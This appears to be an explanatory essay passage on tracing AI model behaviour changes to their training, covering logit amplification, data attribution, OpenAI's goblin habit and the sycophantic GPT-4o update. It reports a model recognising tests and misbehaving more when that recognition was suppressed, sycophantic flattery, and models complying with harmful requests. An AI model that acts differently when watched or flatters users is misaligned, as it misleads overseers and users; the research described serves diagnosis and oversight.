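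Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries without amplification, and once in 30 with it. Amplification can also give early warning during training. After reinforcement learning, one small OLMo model complied with a harmful request in 1% of responses. After 5% of that training, the model refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but complied once in 25 with amplification.

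The method exaggerates these rates on purpose, so they don't show how common a behaviour is in real use. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, and the right value depends on how far the models differ. Amplification would give the pharmacy new behaviours to investigate, but it wouldn't identify the feature or the training data behind them. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead searches similar shifts in a model's logits for signs of what the model learnt, even on unrelated text.

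### Access, labels and frontier models

A pharmacy that rents its model through an API can't use most of these methods, because they require the weights of both models. Amplification needs only the logits, but it needs them for every token, and the two models must divide text into the same tokens. The pharmacy would have to ask its provider to make the comparison, and the provider would need to have kept the old model.

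People or other models also have to name the features, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most. In the small medical model, Ciaperoni and colleagues labelled one of the features that grew stronger "Poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies". This is surprising, because the model had become less likely to recommend urgent care. The label may be inaccurate, or the model may detect emergencies but understate their urgency. Only a further experiment on that feature could show which explanation is right.

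Much of the evidence comes from small models that researchers altered deliberately so they would know what the methods should find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how interpretable these models are depends strongly on how researchers trained them. A method that works on them could therefore fail on an ordinary commercial update, which changes many things at once.

Some evidence comes from larger models. When Anthropic announced its tool for different architectures in March 2026, it had not applied the tool to frontier models, the most capable ones. But its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers both a comparison of internals and the amplification of logits. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the finding that features related to being tested became more active as that model's training went on. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when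 researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests affects some of the model's behaviour "even when not explicitly verbalized".

The model's internals thus showed an influence that its written reasons sometimes omitted. Anthropic has since found that its Mythos 5 model doesn't always say when it is aware of being tested either, and that its reasoning text is harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The Sonnet comparison tracked a general tendency through one model's training. Explaining why a commercial model began to decline one particular question would be harder, and none of these studies attempted it on a frontier model.

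## Tracing a change to its training

Comparing two models' internals may show that an update strengthened a feature, but not which part of the training strengthened it. The cause may be a training example or a reward, and the model has no record of either to use when explaining its response. For example, the developer of the pharmacy's new model might have added a reward that heavily penalised medical mistakes, which made refusing the safest choice. The model would then refuse more often, but its rationales might still cite only the policy.

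### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI traced a change to a reward of this kind after its models began mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases could have come from the new model or from a change in what users were asking.

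The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses from the "Nerdy" personality. Users who chose this option got a system prompt telling the model to be a playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the prompt alone might explain the correlation, since telling a model to be playful encourages odd metaphors. People who chose Nerdy may also have asked more questions about fantasy games.

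OpenAI next looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It compared responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other responses to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature responses higher. Differences between tasks can't explain this, because each comparison was within one task.

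Chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest number that could produce this percentage (16 of 21). A reward with no bias for or against creatures would favor them in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. The risk of a fluke is somewhat higher because OpenAI picked this reward from several.

The result is still correlational. Responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher for that reason. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again. Whether the word or the playfulness raised the scores, training on them would make goblins more common.

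This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't directly explain mentions of goblins elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 4% to 8% of responses with the prompt, they might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. The prompt can't have caused the rise in samples that didn't contain it, but another reward or a batch of data used in the same training could have raised both rates. OpenAI is therefore right to say only that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

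OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which a model rewarded for mentioning goblins mentions them more often, and developers reuse some of its responses as examples in later training. Goblin mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, along with unusually many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These examples show that the habit could have spread through the loop, but not how much the loop contributed.

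### What retraining would add

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but this intervention changed the prompt. Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have removed about that many even if the reward had never affected the weights. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples containing creature words, so if a later model mentioned goblins less, we couldn't tell which of these two steps had worked.

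OpenAI does not report a direct test, which would train four copies of one saved checkpoint, one for each combination of including or omitting the reward and the reused examples. If removing the reward stopped the rise in goblins both with and without the Nerdy prompt, the reward would be a cause of both rises. If removing it stopped the rise only with the prompt, something else must have caused the rise without the prompt.

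Each copy would need several training runs, because chance affects training too. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), a small model learnt to answer one nonsense word with another. Three runs with identical settings produced models that did this 100%, 40% and 70% of the time.

Removing the whole reward would also remove the encouragement to be playful. A narrower test would remove only the preference for creatures. Kim and Choi (2026) did something similar with a different preference in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Their small models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with an assigned favourite animal scored them. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the model's own preferences shifted slightly towards the judge's animal, although the model never saw the judge's instructions and the lists were not allowed to include the animals' names. In two set-ups, Kim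 and Choi removed only the part of the scores that differed between judges with different favourites, and the shift disappeared. This is good evidence that a reward can pass on a preference that nobody could find by reading the training text.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a habit of mentioning goblins can spread between prompts. They trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", a Llama model mentioned goblins in 60% of responses with that prompt and 51% with other prompts. When the training used a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, but it spread to other prompts much more if the model had already learnt to mention goblins without a system prompt.

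OpenAI's transfer explanation is plausible, but transfer doesn't happen automatically and may depend on earlier training. Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples, while the Nerdy training used a reward, so their results don't establish what happened in GPT-5.4.

### What a rationale could have revealed

Suppose a user had asked GPT-5.4 why it called a software bug a "little goblin". If the model was running with the Nerdy prompt, it could have cited that prompt's instruction to use language playfully. That explanation might well have been faithful, and it would help explain why Nerdy responses mentioned goblins more often than others. It wouldn't explain why goblins became more common from one model to the next if both had the same instruction.

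Without the Nerdy prompt, the model might have explained that it mentioned a goblin to make the bug easier to remember. That reason would apply equally to a gremlin, or to a goblin in an earlier model's response. Comparing many rationales might have drawn attention to playfulness and so led OpenAI to the Nerdy personality sooner, but it couldn't have shown that a reward scored creature words highly.

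### Two accounts of a sycophantic update

A developer with access to its own records can still give an incomplete explanation. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a technology blogger, called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed on 2 May.

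OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes, including in how it used feedback, memory and newer data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

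For example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.50. Raising that share to 50% puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.65 to 0.60, even though the individual scores are the same.

The second account replaced a single cause with a combination of causes, and also explained why testing had missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but this was weak reassurance because the trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

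OpenAI says it usually tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it could have measured sycophancy with each change alone and in combination, as the pharmacy did with its refusals. Neither account includes such a test, so the rewards are still only a suspected cause of the sycophancy.

Studies of open models disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three models at successive stages of training. On all three tests, each model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards.

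But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training raised the rate at which one of those models, OLMo 3 7B, abandoned a correct answer when a user objected from 12% to 32%. On a similar test with different questions and increasingly elaborate objections, Yang and colleagues found a rise only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Which training stage seems responsible therefore depends partly on how researchers measure the behaviour.

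Blank and colleagues also tested the cause by retraining. In about half of the preference data, a large model had written all the preferred responses and a small model all the rejected ones. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training with the preferred and rejected responses swapped produced a rate of 0.6%. The preference labels therefore made a large difference, but the researchers found no overt examples of sycophantic agreement in the data. Someone could have missed the cause by reading the training examples, just as they could by reading the model's rationales.

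### Estimating the influence of each example

A developer who has no particular suspect can use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each example i an importance w_i, which is 1 if the example is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. Let f(w) be some measurement of the trained model, such as its probability of refusing the ibuprofen question. The estimate is

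f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ g_i × (w_i − 1)

where f(1) is the measurement when every example is included, and g_i is the influence of example i, the rate at which f changes as its importance changes. If three examples have influences of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.005, removing all three should lower the probability of refusing by 0.025.

The difficulty is finding g_i without retraining the model for every example. The usual approximation, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, take as their starting point, is

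g_i ≈ −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_i

Here ∇f shows how small changes to the model's weights would affect the behaviour, and ∇L_i shows how they would affect the model's error on example i. H describes how the training error curves as the weights change. An example has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour.

This takes a lot of computation for a large model. Scoring 1,000 examples took Kowal and colleagues about 19 minutes, not counting estimating H. A shortcut that measures how strongly each example activates an internal direction for the behaviour took 57 seconds. MAGIC avoids approximating g_i by working backwards through the whole training run. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the developer has to repeat it for each response of interest.

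To check their estimates, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the examples used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, retrained it each time, and compared its errors on test questions with the errors they had predicted. They kept the order of the examples and other random choices fixed, so that only the data differed. The correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.97, while two older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed more data, because the formula assumes that the effects of removing each example add up.

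A method that predicts the effect of removing random examples may still not find the cause of a behaviour, so researchers also remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain the model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that this significantly reduced an OLMo 2 model's compliance with harmful requests that it had refused before preference training. But when Blank and colleagues used the same method on sycophancy, removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 examples had little effect. They conclude that many examples each contributed a little to the behaviour.

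Attribution can also be harder when many documents teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents responsible. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share that one leading method found fell from about 90% to below 10%. A habit with many sources, like the goblins in GPT-5.5's training examples, could be hard to trace for the same reason.

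Tracing a change to reinforcement learning is harder still, because the training data are the model's own responses and their scores. In his nonsense-word experiment, Nautiyal knew which rewarded responses had taught the habit. Ranking training steps by the size of the update, without considering the habit, found those responses at least as well as the best attribution method in two of three runs. Attribution scores did not reliably find the cause, but retraining did. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without those responses made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other responses at random had no effect.

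### What outsiders can check

Before OpenAI explained the goblin problem, outsiders saw a sign of it in the published system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the prompt twice told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI later published a command that runs Codex without this instruction, so users can run the same tasks with and without it and count the mentions of goblins. If goblins appear more often without the instruction, it was suppressing a habit that came from the weights or from the rest of the prompt.

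People who saved earlier responses can also check whether goblins became more common. They can't check Nerdy's share of the mentions, the reward's scores or the rates during training, because only OpenAI has those records. Downloadable weights alone wouldn't be enough to trace a change to its training. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy because the developers of the models they studied had also released checkpoints from each stage and most of the training data.

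When a model's training data are private, researchers can search a similar public collection instead. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) did this and identified kinds of documents that may have shaped the models it studied, but it couldn't establish whether the models had trained on those documents or whether the documents had any effect.

Outsiders can still test what a developer's explanation predicts. If OpenAI is right about the goblins, models trained without the reward and the creature-filled examples should mention goblins less often. A drop in mentions would support the explanation, though it wouldn't show which of the two changes mattered, and a continued rise would count against it.

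The pharmacy could do the same with its rented model. Suppose the developer says that a new reward penalised unsafe advice about combining medicines. Refusals should then have risen for questions about combinations, including some the developer has never seen, but much less for questions about how to store a single medicine. If they rose equally for both, the developer's explanation would be incomplete or wrong.
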